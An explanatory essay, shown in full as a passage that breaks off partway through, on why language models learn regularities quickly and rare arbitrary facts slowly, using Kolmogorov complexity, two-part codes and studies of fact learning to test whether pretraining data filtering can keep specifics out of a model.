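# Why language models learn general regularities readily but rare contingent facts slowly

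## What a language model learns from text, and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a very large body of text called the corpus.

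Language models learn grammar, the meanings of ordinary words, simple arithmetic and the better-known laws of science early in training and reliably. They often learn a fact that appears only a few times in the corpus, such as the birth date of someone who is not famous, late or never. One explanation comes from information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can write data down. A law of science is a short rule that lets a model predict many observations, whereas a birth date follows from no rule, so the model must store it separately. If this explanation is right, it also suggests that leaving a rare fact out of the corpus should keep the model from ever knowing it, which would give developers a way to control what a model knows.

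### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), after the text "So long and thanks for", the model puts a probability of 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To write text, the model picks one token from this distribution, appends it, and computes a new distribution for the next one. It answers questions the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a well-trained model should put a high probability on "Charles" and, once that is appended, on "Darwin".

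Jurafsky and Martin also use unfinished sentences to show how much a model can learn from this one task. Knowing some arithmetic helps to complete "The square root of 4 is", and knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps to complete a sentence about the book's author. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because each has a next token to which the model assigned some probability.

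The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, so the network can't store all of its training text word for word. Training corpora typically contain a hundred billion to a hundred trillion tokens, according to the physics paper *Large Language Models* (2025).

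Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of text from the corpus, computes the probability the model gives each actual next token, and combines these into a single number, the loss, which is high when the probabilities are low. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Last, it makes a gradient update, moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

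Each training update averages over a large batch of text. In the training run behind *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an open project on AI search agents, the batch grew in three doublings from 262,144 tokens to 2,097,152. A twenty-token sentence giving somebody's birth date makes up about a hundred-thousandth of the larger batch.

### Loss as code length

The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, and their unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.) Researchers usually report the average per token. The total for a text is

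total loss = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after the first.

This total is also, to within a digit or two, the number of binary digits needed to write the text down with the model's help. For example, the token with probability 1/8 could be one of eight equally probable continuations. We can label these 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, so three digits are enough to record which one occurred.

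When the probabilities are unequal, arithmetic coding does the same job. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 leave a piece of width 1/8, which takes about three binary digits to identify. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the exact text. Better predictions leave a wider final piece, which takes fewer digits to identify.

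In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compressed the text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. But the figure for Llama 2 excludes the model itself, which the recipient needs to decode the text. Counting its parameters at two bytes each brings the total to about fourteen times the size of the original text.

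The total code length therefore has two parts, the length of the model and the length of the data when encoded with the model's help. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, base their theory of what language models learn on this two-part code. Storing knowledge in the parameters lengthens the first part but shortens the second each time that knowledge helps to predict a token. The second part never shrinks to zero, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways and no model can predict for certain which one a writer will choose.

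Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that any efficient next-token predictor yields an efficient compressor whose average code length for a whole text exceeds the model's total loss by at most 2 bits. The converse holds for compressors that preserve order, meaning that the codes sort in the same order as the original texts. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient compressor that doesn't preserve order can compress some data to the theoretical limit even though no efficient predictor can predict that data well. The first result matters for training because it means that a model with a lower loss gives a shorter code.

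### A pendulum and a birth date

A pendulum's period, the time of one full swing there and back, grows with the square root of its length. For small swings, a pendulum 25 centimetres long takes about one second, one of 1 metre about two, and one of 4 metres about four. Physics textbooks contain this rule, and its consequences appear throughout the corpus in homework problems, laboratory reports and pages on clock repair, with different numbers each time. The rule is a regularity, a pattern that holds across many cases, so one short statement predicts all of them. A model that has learned the rule can predict the period of a pendulum whose length never appeared in the corpus.

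An obscure village organist's birth date, 14 March 1837, might appear on two genealogy pages and nowhere else. The date is a contingent fact, meaning that it could have been different and no general rule determines it. If a model can only narrow the birth to a particular 100-year period and assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 36,525 days, its loss is about 15 bits each time the date appears. A model that has learned the date has almost no loss on it, but knowing the date does not help it predict the next organist's.

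Contingent facts differ in how much the rest of the training text helps to predict them. Paris might not have been the capital of France, but a model could guess from texts about embassies and ministries that it is, even if no sentence in the corpus stated it. Nothing else in the text helps to predict the organist's birthday, though a marriage record that gives an age may help to predict the year of birth. A contingent fact is arbitrary if nothing else in the training text helps to predict it.

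### Exposure, recall and the long tail

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training text, in any wording. The organist's birth date has two exposures. Recall means giving the fact correctly when asked, without consulting documents or a search engine.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated exposures and measured recall for several published models. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, they counted the documents in the corpus that mention both Dante and Florence. They then asked the model the question without any background text, after four sample questions with answers to set the format. The count is a rough estimate of exposures. Of 300 matched documents they read, one per question, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Recall still rose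 steeply with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when the corpus held about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held about ten thousand.

Most facts have only a few exposures in a corpus, and together these facts form its long tail. The best-known description of such a distribution is Zipf's law, which linguists first applied to words. Under this law, an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. A few words therefore make up much of the text. The 256 most common English words make up half of it, according to the University of Toronto's *Corpora and Smoothing* (2026), a set of lecture slides. Suppose that facts followed the law exactly and that the most common fact had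 a million exposures. The thousandth fact would have a thousand exposures and the hundred-thousandth would have ten. Of the million facts with at least one exposure, about 900,000 would have ten or fewer, and together they would account for only a sixth of all exposures. Real facts may not follow the law exactly, but Pan and colleagues assume a distribution of similar shape in their theory.

### The argument

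Set out in steps, the explanation from information theory and the advice that follows from it have four premises and a conclusion.

1. Regularities are compressible and contingent facts are not.
2. Training to predict text acquires first what shortens the code most.
3. A model must therefore store each contingent fact on its own, and it needs repeated exposures to do so.
4. A model cannot acquire a fact that is absent from its training text and that it cannot compute from the rest.

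Conclusion: leaving rare specifics out of the training text keeps a model from knowing them.

Premise 1 is about data, and its truth doesn't depend on language models. The formal measure behind it is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Premise 2 is about the order in which a model learns things during training. It leaves open whether a model trained for long enough will learn the organist's birthday.

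Premise 3 can be tested by measuring how many exposures a given model needs before it recalls a fact reliably. The premise also matters to anyone who tries to remove a fact from the training data and misses a copy. If two genealogy pages are too few for the model to learn the date, one overlooked page does no harm.

Premise 4 requires both that the fact is missing from the corpus and that the model cannot work it out from the remaining text. The period of a pendulum 37 centimetres long may well be missing from a corpus, but a model with the square-root rule and one measured example can compute it. The conclusion includes only the first condition. The second is left to premise 1, on which a contingent fact does not follow from anything else, but this assumes that rare specifics are arbitrary facts.

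The argument matters because developers already rely on its conclusion when they remove hazardous specifics from training text and try to keep general science. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes such filtering as widely used in production models. If a model can acquire the specifics anyway, the filtering doesn't protect anyone.

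## Compressible laws and incompressible facts

Premise 1 is that regularities are compressible and contingent facts are not. We can test this by writing laws and facts as binary strings and asking how short a program could print each one.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and Solomonoff seems to have been first, according to Votsis's *Philosophy of Science and Information*. A million-digit string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because the program only needs to print "01" 500,000 times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record.

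The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. This is called the invariance theorem. Suppose the shortest program for some string is 5,000 bits long in one language. A programmer can write an interpreter in a second language that runs programs written in the first, and attach the 5,000 bits to it. The interpreter's length is the same for every string, so the string's shortest program in the second language is at most 5,000 bits plus that fixed length. The same holds in the other direction.

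The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can dominate the complexity of short ones. For example, one could design a programming language in which a single command prints "14 March 1837". The complexity of a single birth date therefore means little, and useful comparisons involve long lists.

A simple count proves that most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than n digits. Each program prints at most one string, so at least one string of every length is incompressible. By the same count, at least half of all strings of a given length can't be shortened by more than 1 bit, and at least three-quarters can't be shortened by more than 2, as *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* sets out. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10.

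No general procedure finds the shortest program for a string. A compressor such as gzip gives only an upper limit on K(x), since a better program may exist, and lower limits are harder to establish. Chaitin showed that every formal system of mathematics has a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). So we may be unable to prove that a particular long list of birth dates is incompressible, even though the counting argument makes it overwhelmingly likely. The essay *most complex things are not very compressible* argues similarly that a tiny program that prints *Romeo and Juliet* is extremely unlikely to exist, though we can't prove that none does.

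### What a fact costs given everything else

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. This is the quantity that matters for a learner, because a learner always has some background when it encounters a fact. By the time a language model reaches the organist's birth date, it has trained on a great deal of other text and can use the earlier words on the page. Specifying the date might take 15 bits on its own, but almost none if the page had already given the date of death and, as some old gravestones do, the age in years, months and days.

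Take 1,000 pendulums with lengths in whole millimetres up to 1 metre, and a list of their periods in milliseconds. A period in this range has about 2,000 possible values, so the list takes about 11 bits per pendulum, or 11,000 bits in all. Given the lengths, one formula produces every period:

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A program containing this formula might take 300 bits, and it would take the same 300 bits for a million pendulums. But the saving depends on having the lengths. If someone picked them at random, they cost about 10 bits each, and without them the periods would cost about as much even to a learner that knew the formula.

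Now take 1,000 unrelated people and suppose that the learner already knows each person's year of birth. That leaves 365 possible days (ignoring leap years), and log₂ 365 is about 8.5, so the list of birthdays costs about 8,500 bits. This follows a general rule, which *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)* (2009) includes: picking out one member of a known set costs at most the logarithm of the set's size, plus a constant. For nearly all such lists there is no cheaper way. By the counting argument, fewer than one list in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Supplying the people's names doesn't help as supplying the lengths did, because a name has nothing to do with a day of the year. (Where parents name children after the saint of the day, it helps a little.)

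Births are not spread quite evenly over the year, but a list of 1,000 dates is too short to make that pattern worth describing. If one half of the year had 10% more births than the other, the best code would save less than 2 bits on the whole list, and describing the pattern would take more bits than that. On a million dates it would save about 1,600 bits, which could easily be more than the description takes.

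Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, draw a similar distinction for light bending as it passes from air into glass. Snell's law gives the ray's angle inside the glass from the angle at which it arrives. The arriving angles may be regular or random, depending on how the experimenter chose them. In both cases the angles inside the glass can be calculated from the arriving angles, and Chibbaro and Vulpiani accept this as a genuine form of compression.

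### Laws as compressions of data

The idea that scientific laws are compressions is older than the computer. In the nineteenth century the physicist Ernst Mach described laws as abridged descriptions that save people from recording facts one by one. Solomonoff restated the idea in terms of programs, writing that each law can become "a method of compactly coding the empirical data" behind it. The physicist Paul Davies gave the example of Newton's laws, which link the planets' positions at all times to their positions and velocities at one time. The laws and the data for that one time can therefore replace a long table of positions.

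Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, defends the stronger view that something is a law of nature because it is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all of nature's data. This algorithmic theory competes with the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which the laws are the axioms of the deductive system that best balances simplicity and informativeness.

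Lewis recognised that simplicity depends on vocabulary. If we invent a predicate F that is true of everything in exactly those worlds where a complicated theory holds, the theory shrinks to "everything is F". Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, argues that the invariance theorem makes this problem more manageable if we measure simplicity by compression. Translating "everything is F" into ordinary language requires defining F, which takes bits too. Compression also allows some laws to be more fundamental than others. Wheeler considers Newton's laws more fundamental than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because they compress data about falling bodies on Earth as well as planets.

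Premise 1 requires only that laws compress data, not that compressing data is what makes them laws.

### Noise and two-part codes

In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, McAllister (2003) denies even the weaker claim. Every measurement reflects both the phenomenon under study and perturbations, such as friction, vibration and temperature changes, that follow no pattern. McAllister concludes that raw data are incompressible and that a law only picks out a pattern that the data show with a certain amount of noise. Wheeler discusses one of McAllister's examples, Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which matched Balmer's data only to within one part in 40,000.

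But a formula with that accuracy still supplies about the first four digits of each wavelength, so only the later digits need to be recorded. Raw measurements can also be compressed without any physics. By Benford's law, about 30% of measured quantities begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with the digit 9. McAllister accepts this but attributes it to the choice of units. Whatever the cause, a code that uses these frequencies saves about 0.3 bits per leading digit.

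Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005 that scientists compress real data all the time. They pointed to dozens of papers, on subjects from protein structure to wildfire prediction, that use a method called minimum message length. Wheeler explains that the method first fits a curve to the data and then records how far each point lies from it. Dowe's *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models* (2010) describes a message whose first part holds all of the structure and whose second part encodes the noise.

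This is a two-part code like the one that Pan and colleagues apply to language models. Its length for data x is

L(x) = the minimum, over models H, of L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

where L(H) is the length of the model and the other term is that of the data given the model. Suppose that errors in timing spread each pendulum's measured period evenly over eight neighbouring millisecond values. The formula no longer gives the measurements exactly, and the residue costs 3 bits per pendulum. The total is 300 bits for the program and 3,000 for the residues, compared with 11,000 for the plain list.

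McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that a two-part message needs as many residues as there are data points. If the universe contains infinitely much data, the message is also infinite and no shorter than the data. McAllister also classed the method as "enumerative" compression, which differs in kind from algorithmic compression. Wheeler, who reports this exchange, replies that nobody has established that the universe is infinite, and that the algorithmic theory sets no limit on how much unstructured data the laws may need as input. The argument from infinity also leaves out the rate of saving, which in the pendulum example is about 8 bits per measurement however long the list gets. A training corpus is finite anyway.

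McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, treats a data set as the sum of a pattern and a remainder, and argues that the remainder is about as complex as the data. This is correct for the pendulums, where the timings and their residues both have a complexity of roughly 3,000 bits. But the timings are still compressible, because they take 11,000 bits to write out, and a string is incompressible only if its complexity is close to its written length.

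McAllister also argues that there are infinitely many ways to split data into pattern and remainder, and that no pattern reflects the world's structure more than another. The height of the sea surface, for example, shows several patterns at once. The Earth's rotation raises the sea at the equator about 20 kilometres above its level at the poles. Uneven gravity makes the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and other factors produce smaller differences, such as 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

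Some of these patterns shorten the data more than others, even if all are equally real. Heights recorded in whole centimetres over a range of 20 kilometres take about 21 bits each. Subtracting the bulge at the equator leaves a range of perhaps 150 metres, which takes about 14 bits per reading. A longer rule that includes the effects of gravity leaves an even smaller residue. The Kolmogorov structure function describes this trade-off between the length of the rule and the size of the residue.

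A two-part code can also put an arbitrary fact in its first part, the model. If the organist's birth date appeared on fifty pages, storing it in the model would take about 15 bits, plus the bits needed to link it to the right name, and would save about 15 bits on every page. The best model of a corpus therefore contains often-repeated facts as well as laws.

### Initial conditions

Laws leave out initial conditions as well as noise. Newton's laws predict the planets' future positions only if we supply their starting positions and velocities. Chibbaro and Vulpiani argue that initial conditions like these are generally incompressible. They illustrate this with the Bernoulli shift, a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left, so 0.1101… becomes 0.101… and then 0.01…. The rule fits on one line, but every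 further step of the forecast requires one more digit of the starting number, and for almost all numbers, no short program can print the digits.

The Bernoulli shift is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting value grow exponentially. A pendulum is not chaotic, so someone who knows its starting angle and speed can predict its swing well. Chibbaro and Vulpiani disagree with Davies's claim that chaotic systems are not compressible. They argue that the laws of these systems can be as short as any others, and that the incompressible part of the systems' behaviour comes from the initial condition.

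This supports premise 1 because it separates a short law from the particular facts the law needs as input. Chibbaro and Vulpiani compare sending a table of logarithms to a friend on Mars with sending lottery results. A few instructions can compute any number of logarithms, but each new lottery draw lengthens the message, as each new birth date would.

Wheeler is more hopeful about compressing the universe as a whole, and uses Rule 30, a cellular automaton, to show how this could work. In Rule 30, a row of cells switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Starting from a single "on" cell, one short rule produces an intricate pattern that is hard to compress for anyone who sees only a small patch. If the universe also began simply and follows deterministic rules, a short program could generate all of history, including the organist's birth. No such program exists if quantum events are fundamentally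 random, as many physicists believe. Even if one did exist, a learner would have to run it and then find the organist among everybody who has ever lived. Premise 1 therefore has to be about how hard a fact is to learn with limited information and computing power, because it can't rest on the claim that no short program generates the world's contingent facts.

### Constants, pi, melting points and surnames

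The fine-structure constant, about 1/137.036, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. It is as general as a law, since it affects the spectrum of every atom. But no accepted theory predicts its value, so even a learner that knows all the laws of physics needs about 40 bits to store its first twelve digits. Wheeler counts constants among the additional data that laws need. If the learner also has precise measurements of atomic spectra, it can calculate the constant from them, just as it can calculate g from the length and period of a pendulum.

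The digits of pi look random but are highly compressible. Wheeler points out that they pass one of the statistical tests McAllister used as evidence that data are incompressible. A million digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits to write out, but a short program can print them. The digits are also not contingent, since pi could not have had another value. Even so, a language model that can't compute the digits before it predicts the next token has to store any it recalls.

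Tungsten melts at about 3,422 °C. In principle, this follows from quantum mechanics and the metal's composition. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complex to solve. Chibbaro and Vulpiani think the link between quantum mechanics and chemistry is weaker than Dirac suggested. For arsine, a compound of arsenic and hydrogen, the equation for an isolated molecule gives a result that experiments contradict, and a correct account has to include the molecule's surroundings.

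A learner that can't do such calculations has to memorize a melting point much as it would a birth date. If it knows only that the value is a whole number of degrees between 0 and 4,000 °C, storing the melting point takes about 12 bits. It can reduce this number by guessing from the melting points of similar metals.

A person's nationality is contingent, but a surname can make it easy to guess. Specifying one of 200 equally likely countries takes 7.6 bits. Suppose that 90% of people called Kowalczyk are Polish and the rest are spread evenly over the other countries. Given the surname, the average falls to about 1.2 bits, so the name provides most of the information.

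Whether a fact is contingent is therefore a separate question from whether it is compressible. Premise 1 holds for the pendulum formula and for unrelated birth dates, but it is too broad as a claim about all contingent facts. It should say that arbitrary facts are incompressible given the learner's other information. This weakens the argument's conclusion, because some rare specifics may be partly predictable, like the nationality of someone named Kowalczyk, rather than arbitrary, like a birth date.

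### When computing time is limited

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run, which makes it a poor guide to what a real learner can get from data. Finzi and colleagues therefore define a two-part code in which the model must work within a time limit T. The best model P* for data X is the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among programs that can generate samples and calculate their probabilities within the limit. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average code length of the data under its predictions. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and measures how much structure a learner with this time limit can find. The average code length under P* is the time-bounded entropy, and measures what remains unpredictable.

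The list of 1,000 birthdays has about 8,500 bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model just assigns every day the same probability. Given the pendulum lengths, the noisy timings have about 300 bits of epiplexity and about 3,000 bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated access keys, which contain a lot of information but almost nothing to learn.

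The time limit makes the greatest difference for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A million-bit string generated from a 256-bit seed has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the generator and the seed can reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner without the seed, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to constant. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that secure generators exist. Without the seed, a learner with realistic computing power can do no better than treat the string as a list of arbitrary facts.

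Limited computing time can also give a learner more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes from one step to the next. A learner with unlimited time could rely on these rules alone. Finzi and colleagues point out that a learner with less time does better to learn the moving shapes that emerge and how they interact, although the rules don't mention them. Chemists' rules of thumb about melting points are similarly useful because solving the underlying equations takes too long.

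What counts as structure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to simulated markets. A deterministic simulator can teach a model about financial crises if the model sees only the price movements and must find the patterns itself. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the price movements given that code can fall sharply. This conditional epiplexity is the counterpart of conditional complexity for a learner with limited time.

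There may also be too little data to infer a short law. Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate that inferring a deterministic law from a system's behaviour with even fair accuracy takes about 10¹² observations if the behaviour has six dimensions, and 10¹⁶ if it has eight. Language models can often avoid this problem because textbooks state the laws outright.

One way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and add up how far its loss exceeds its final level throughout training. The total roughly measures how much the network has learned. Finzi and colleagues report that the epiplexity of a typical data set is orders of magnitude smaller than its random information. For text, that random information includes arbitrary facts, such as birth dates, and choices of wording.

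## Why training to predict text acquires regularities first

A short rule that predicts a great deal of text can still be hard to learn, so premise 1 does not establish the order in which a model learns patterns. Premise 2 is that models first learn the patterns that shorten the code most. We can test this by working out how much of the loss different patterns account for, and then looking at what models learn as training proceeds.

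### Shares of the loss

Suppose that one grammatical rule saves one bit on each of ten billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. A model that learns the rule shortens its code for the corpus by ten billion bits. A fact that saves ten bits in each of fifty places shortens the code by only 500 bits. The rule saves twenty million times as many bits in total, even though the fact saves ten times as many wherever it appears.

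Individual training updates show the same imbalance. With batches of about two million tokens, one pass through the corpus takes about 477,000 updates. The rule affects about 21,000 tokens in a typical batch, so almost every update moves the parameters towards it, whereas the fact appears in only about one batch in 9,500.

These totals leave out the storage that the rule and the fact require, but the benefit of learning each easily outweighs it. A model with enough capacity therefore gains by learning the fact too, and we can conclude from the totals only that it will learn the rule first.

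The arithmetic probably overstates the handicap of rare material. In plain gradient descent, each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Most language models train with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter that seldom receives a gradient can still move a good distance when it does. Kunstner and colleagues found in 2024 that Adam outperforms plain gradient descent on language by making faster progress on rare tokens. *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (2025) extends this result and attributes much of Adam's advantage to separate learning rates for each token in the input and output layers. But Adam helps more with rare tokens than with rare facts. The tokens "14", "March" and "1837" are all common, and only their combination with the organist's name is rare.

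### The Kolmogorov structure function

The Kolmogorov structure function gives the shortest code for some data X that a model of limited size can achieve. For a budget of B bits, it is

h_X(B) = the minimum of −log₂ P_M(X), over all models M with K(P_M) ≤ B

where P_M(X) is the probability that model M gives to the data and K(P_M) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities. To find the value at one budget, we would list every model that fits within B bits, work out the code length of the data under each, and keep the smallest. Repeating this for larger budgets gives a curve that never rises, because a model that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. No general procedure can compute the curve, for the same reason that none can compute K.

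Pan and colleagues illustrate the curve with a string in three segments: the first alternates, the second has a subtler pattern involving prime numbers, and the third is random. Suppose each segment has a million bits, and the second has a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else. With almost no budget, the code is three million bits long. A few dozen bits can describe the alternation, which shortens the code to two million bits. A few dozen more can record that 1s are rare in the second segment, which shortens that segment's code to about 400,000 bits. Once the budget allows a program that finds primes, the whole code shrinks to a million bits. After that, each further bit of budget shortens the code by only one bit, because a model can only copy the random segment.

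The model at the start of this last stretch is the minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest model that contains all the structure in the data and none of the noise. From there on, B + h_X(B) roughly equals K(X), and no two-part code can be much shorter than K(X).

A text corpus has patterns that range from very common to very rare, so its curve has many small steps rather than two or three large ones. Pan and colleagues argue that the best small model of a corpus captures syntax, because syntax helps predict every sentence. A larger model adds common facts, then rarer ones, and a model larger than the minimal sufficient statistic memorises incidental phrasing.

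This ordering depends on the properties of text. Earlier work showed that the structure function can take essentially any non-increasing shape that stays above the limit set by K(X), so information theory alone doesn't explain why syntax comes before facts. The structure function also compares models of different sizes, whereas a language model has all its parameters from the first update. A model with seven billion parameters has enough capacity to store the organist's birthday before training begins. To explain why it learns grammar sooner, we need a theory of how loss falls as the amount of text grows.

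### A fixed syntax and a growing stock of facts

Pan and colleagues base their theory on an idealised process for generating text, which they call the Syntax-Knowledge model. To produce a sentence, the process draws a piece of knowledge, uses it to select a set of sentence patterns, and then draws a wording from that set. For example, it might express Alice's date of birth as "Alice was born on January 1, 2000" or "Alice entered the world on January 1, 2000".

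The syntax part has a fixed size. It consists of n_s sets of sentence patterns, each with d_syn parameters. The knowledge part grows with the amount of text, according to a rule called the Pitman–Yor process. Statisticians usually describe this as a restaurant in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Here a customer is a sentence and a table is a cluster of knowledge, such as the facts about one person. When customer n arrives and finds K occupied tables, the probabilities are

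(N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β) for joining table k, which has N_k customers

(β + αK) / (n − 1 + β) for starting a new table

The parameter α, called the discount, lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes new clusters more common. The parameter β matters mostly at the beginning. Larger clusters are more likely to gain new sentences, so a few clusters account for many sentences while new clusters keep appearing. After n sentences there are roughly n^α clusters, and the frequency of the i-th most common one is roughly proportional to i^(−1/α), which is a steeper power law than Zipf's.

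For text generated in this way, Pan and colleagues prove that the average excess loss per sentence of the best possible learner is at most of the order of

C_knw / N^(1−α) + C_syn / N

The excess loss is the loss beyond that of a predictor that knew the generating process from the start. N is the number of sentences, α is the discount, C_knw is the number of parameters that describe one cluster of knowledge, and C_syn is n_s × d_syn, the number of parameters in the whole syntax. The bound omits constant and logarithmic factors.

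The second term shrinks faster because the syntax has a fixed number of parameters. Each takes a roughly fixed number of bits to learn, so averaging the total over N sentences gives C_syn / N. The number of bits needed for knowledge keeps growing. After N sentences the learner has encountered about N^α clusters, each requiring C_knw bits, and dividing that total by N gives the first term.

Pan and colleagues estimate from how loss falls on real web text that the frequencies of facts follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5, which puts α at about 0.7. With that value, training on a thousand times as much text reduces the syntax term by a factor of 1,000 and the knowledge term by a factor of about 8.

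The bound is only an upper limit, but Pan and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the theory, with questions and answers but no syntax, the excess loss on knowledge falls at this rate and no faster. A more serious limitation is that syntax in the theory is both finite and present in every sentence, so we can't use the theorem to determine which of these properties leads a model to learn grammar early.

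### Facts that a small model never learns

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 400,000 people. Each person had a date and city of birth, a university, a major, an employer and that employer's city. Each attribute had fifty templates to vary the wording. The number of times each person appeared followed a power law.

At the start of training, the loss fell for everyone, however often they appeared in the training data, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the model learning syntax. The loss then fell fastest for the people who appeared most often, and the loss for rarer people fell later. Premise 2 predicts this order.

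However, a model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made through the data. Larger models learned rarer facts. The figure of 508 comes from one tiny model trained on one artificial corpus, so it does not establish how many exposures larger models need.

The theory explains the cutoff as a problem of allocating memory. A model with a capacity of C bits spends m_i bits on fact i, and the best allocation minimises

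p₁D₁(m₁) + p₂D₂(m₂) + p₃D₃(m₃) + …, subject to m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + … ≤ C

where p_i is the frequency of fact i and D_i(m_i) is the excess loss that remains on it after the model has spent m_i bits. One more bit spent on a fact reduces the total in proportion to that fact's frequency. The best allocation therefore keeps spending on common facts until the next bit would do more good on a rarer one, and facts below a certain frequency get nothing. Under the theory's assumptions, a model with twice the capacity reaches about twice as far down the ranking.

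In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes training in similar terms. Just as a JPEG leaves out colour variations that the eye barely notices, a language model leaves out information that doesn't help it predict text. When a model has too little capacity, premise 2 applies to what it learns at all, as well as what it learns first.

The gradual order also requires that some people appear more often than others. When all 400,000 people appeared equally often, models below a critical size learned almost nothing about most attributes, and models somewhat above it learned several at once.

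Pan and colleagues then trained models of the same kind on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested them with PopQA, a set of questions about long-tail facts. Smaller models again failed on the rarest facts, while larger ones could recall rarer facts. This evidence is less exact than the evidence from the artificial corpus, because the researchers used each answer's popularity to estimate how often the fact appeared.

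### The plateau before recall

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed training on similar biographies more closely, mostly with a 44-million-parameter network. They drew each attribute at random from a list, such as 800 cities or 100 majors, so nothing else in the text could predict it. When they tested a model on a person, they used wordings it had never seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

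A model that knows these lists, but nothing about particular people, has a loss that we can calculate in advance. Zucchet and colleagues call this the no-knowledge baseline, and with their lists it comes to about 9.8 bits per attribute. The loss went through three phases:

1. It fell very quickly to the baseline. By then the model could tell that a sentence called for a university, but it gave every university about the same probability.
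2. It stayed at the baseline, often for thousands of updates, while the model knew only general statistics.
3. It fell below the baseline as the model began to link particular people with their attributes.

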